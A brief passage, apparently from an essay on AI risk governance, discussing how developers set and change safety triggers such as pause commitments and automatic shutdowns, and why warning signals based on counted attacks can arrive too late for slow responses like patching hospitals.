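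A company can also change a trigger that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it replaced its original commitment to pause. A trigger can malfunction even if everyone respects it, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026.

Some warnings come too late even when the monitoring system works well. If criminals need six months to learn to use a model, three months without attacks is weak evidence about the harm to come. A developer should therefore choose a trigger based on how long the response would take. Suppose withdrawing public access takes a day but patching the country's hospitals takes a year. A count of successful attacks could usefully trigger the withdrawal, but the patching would have to begin before there were any attacks to count.
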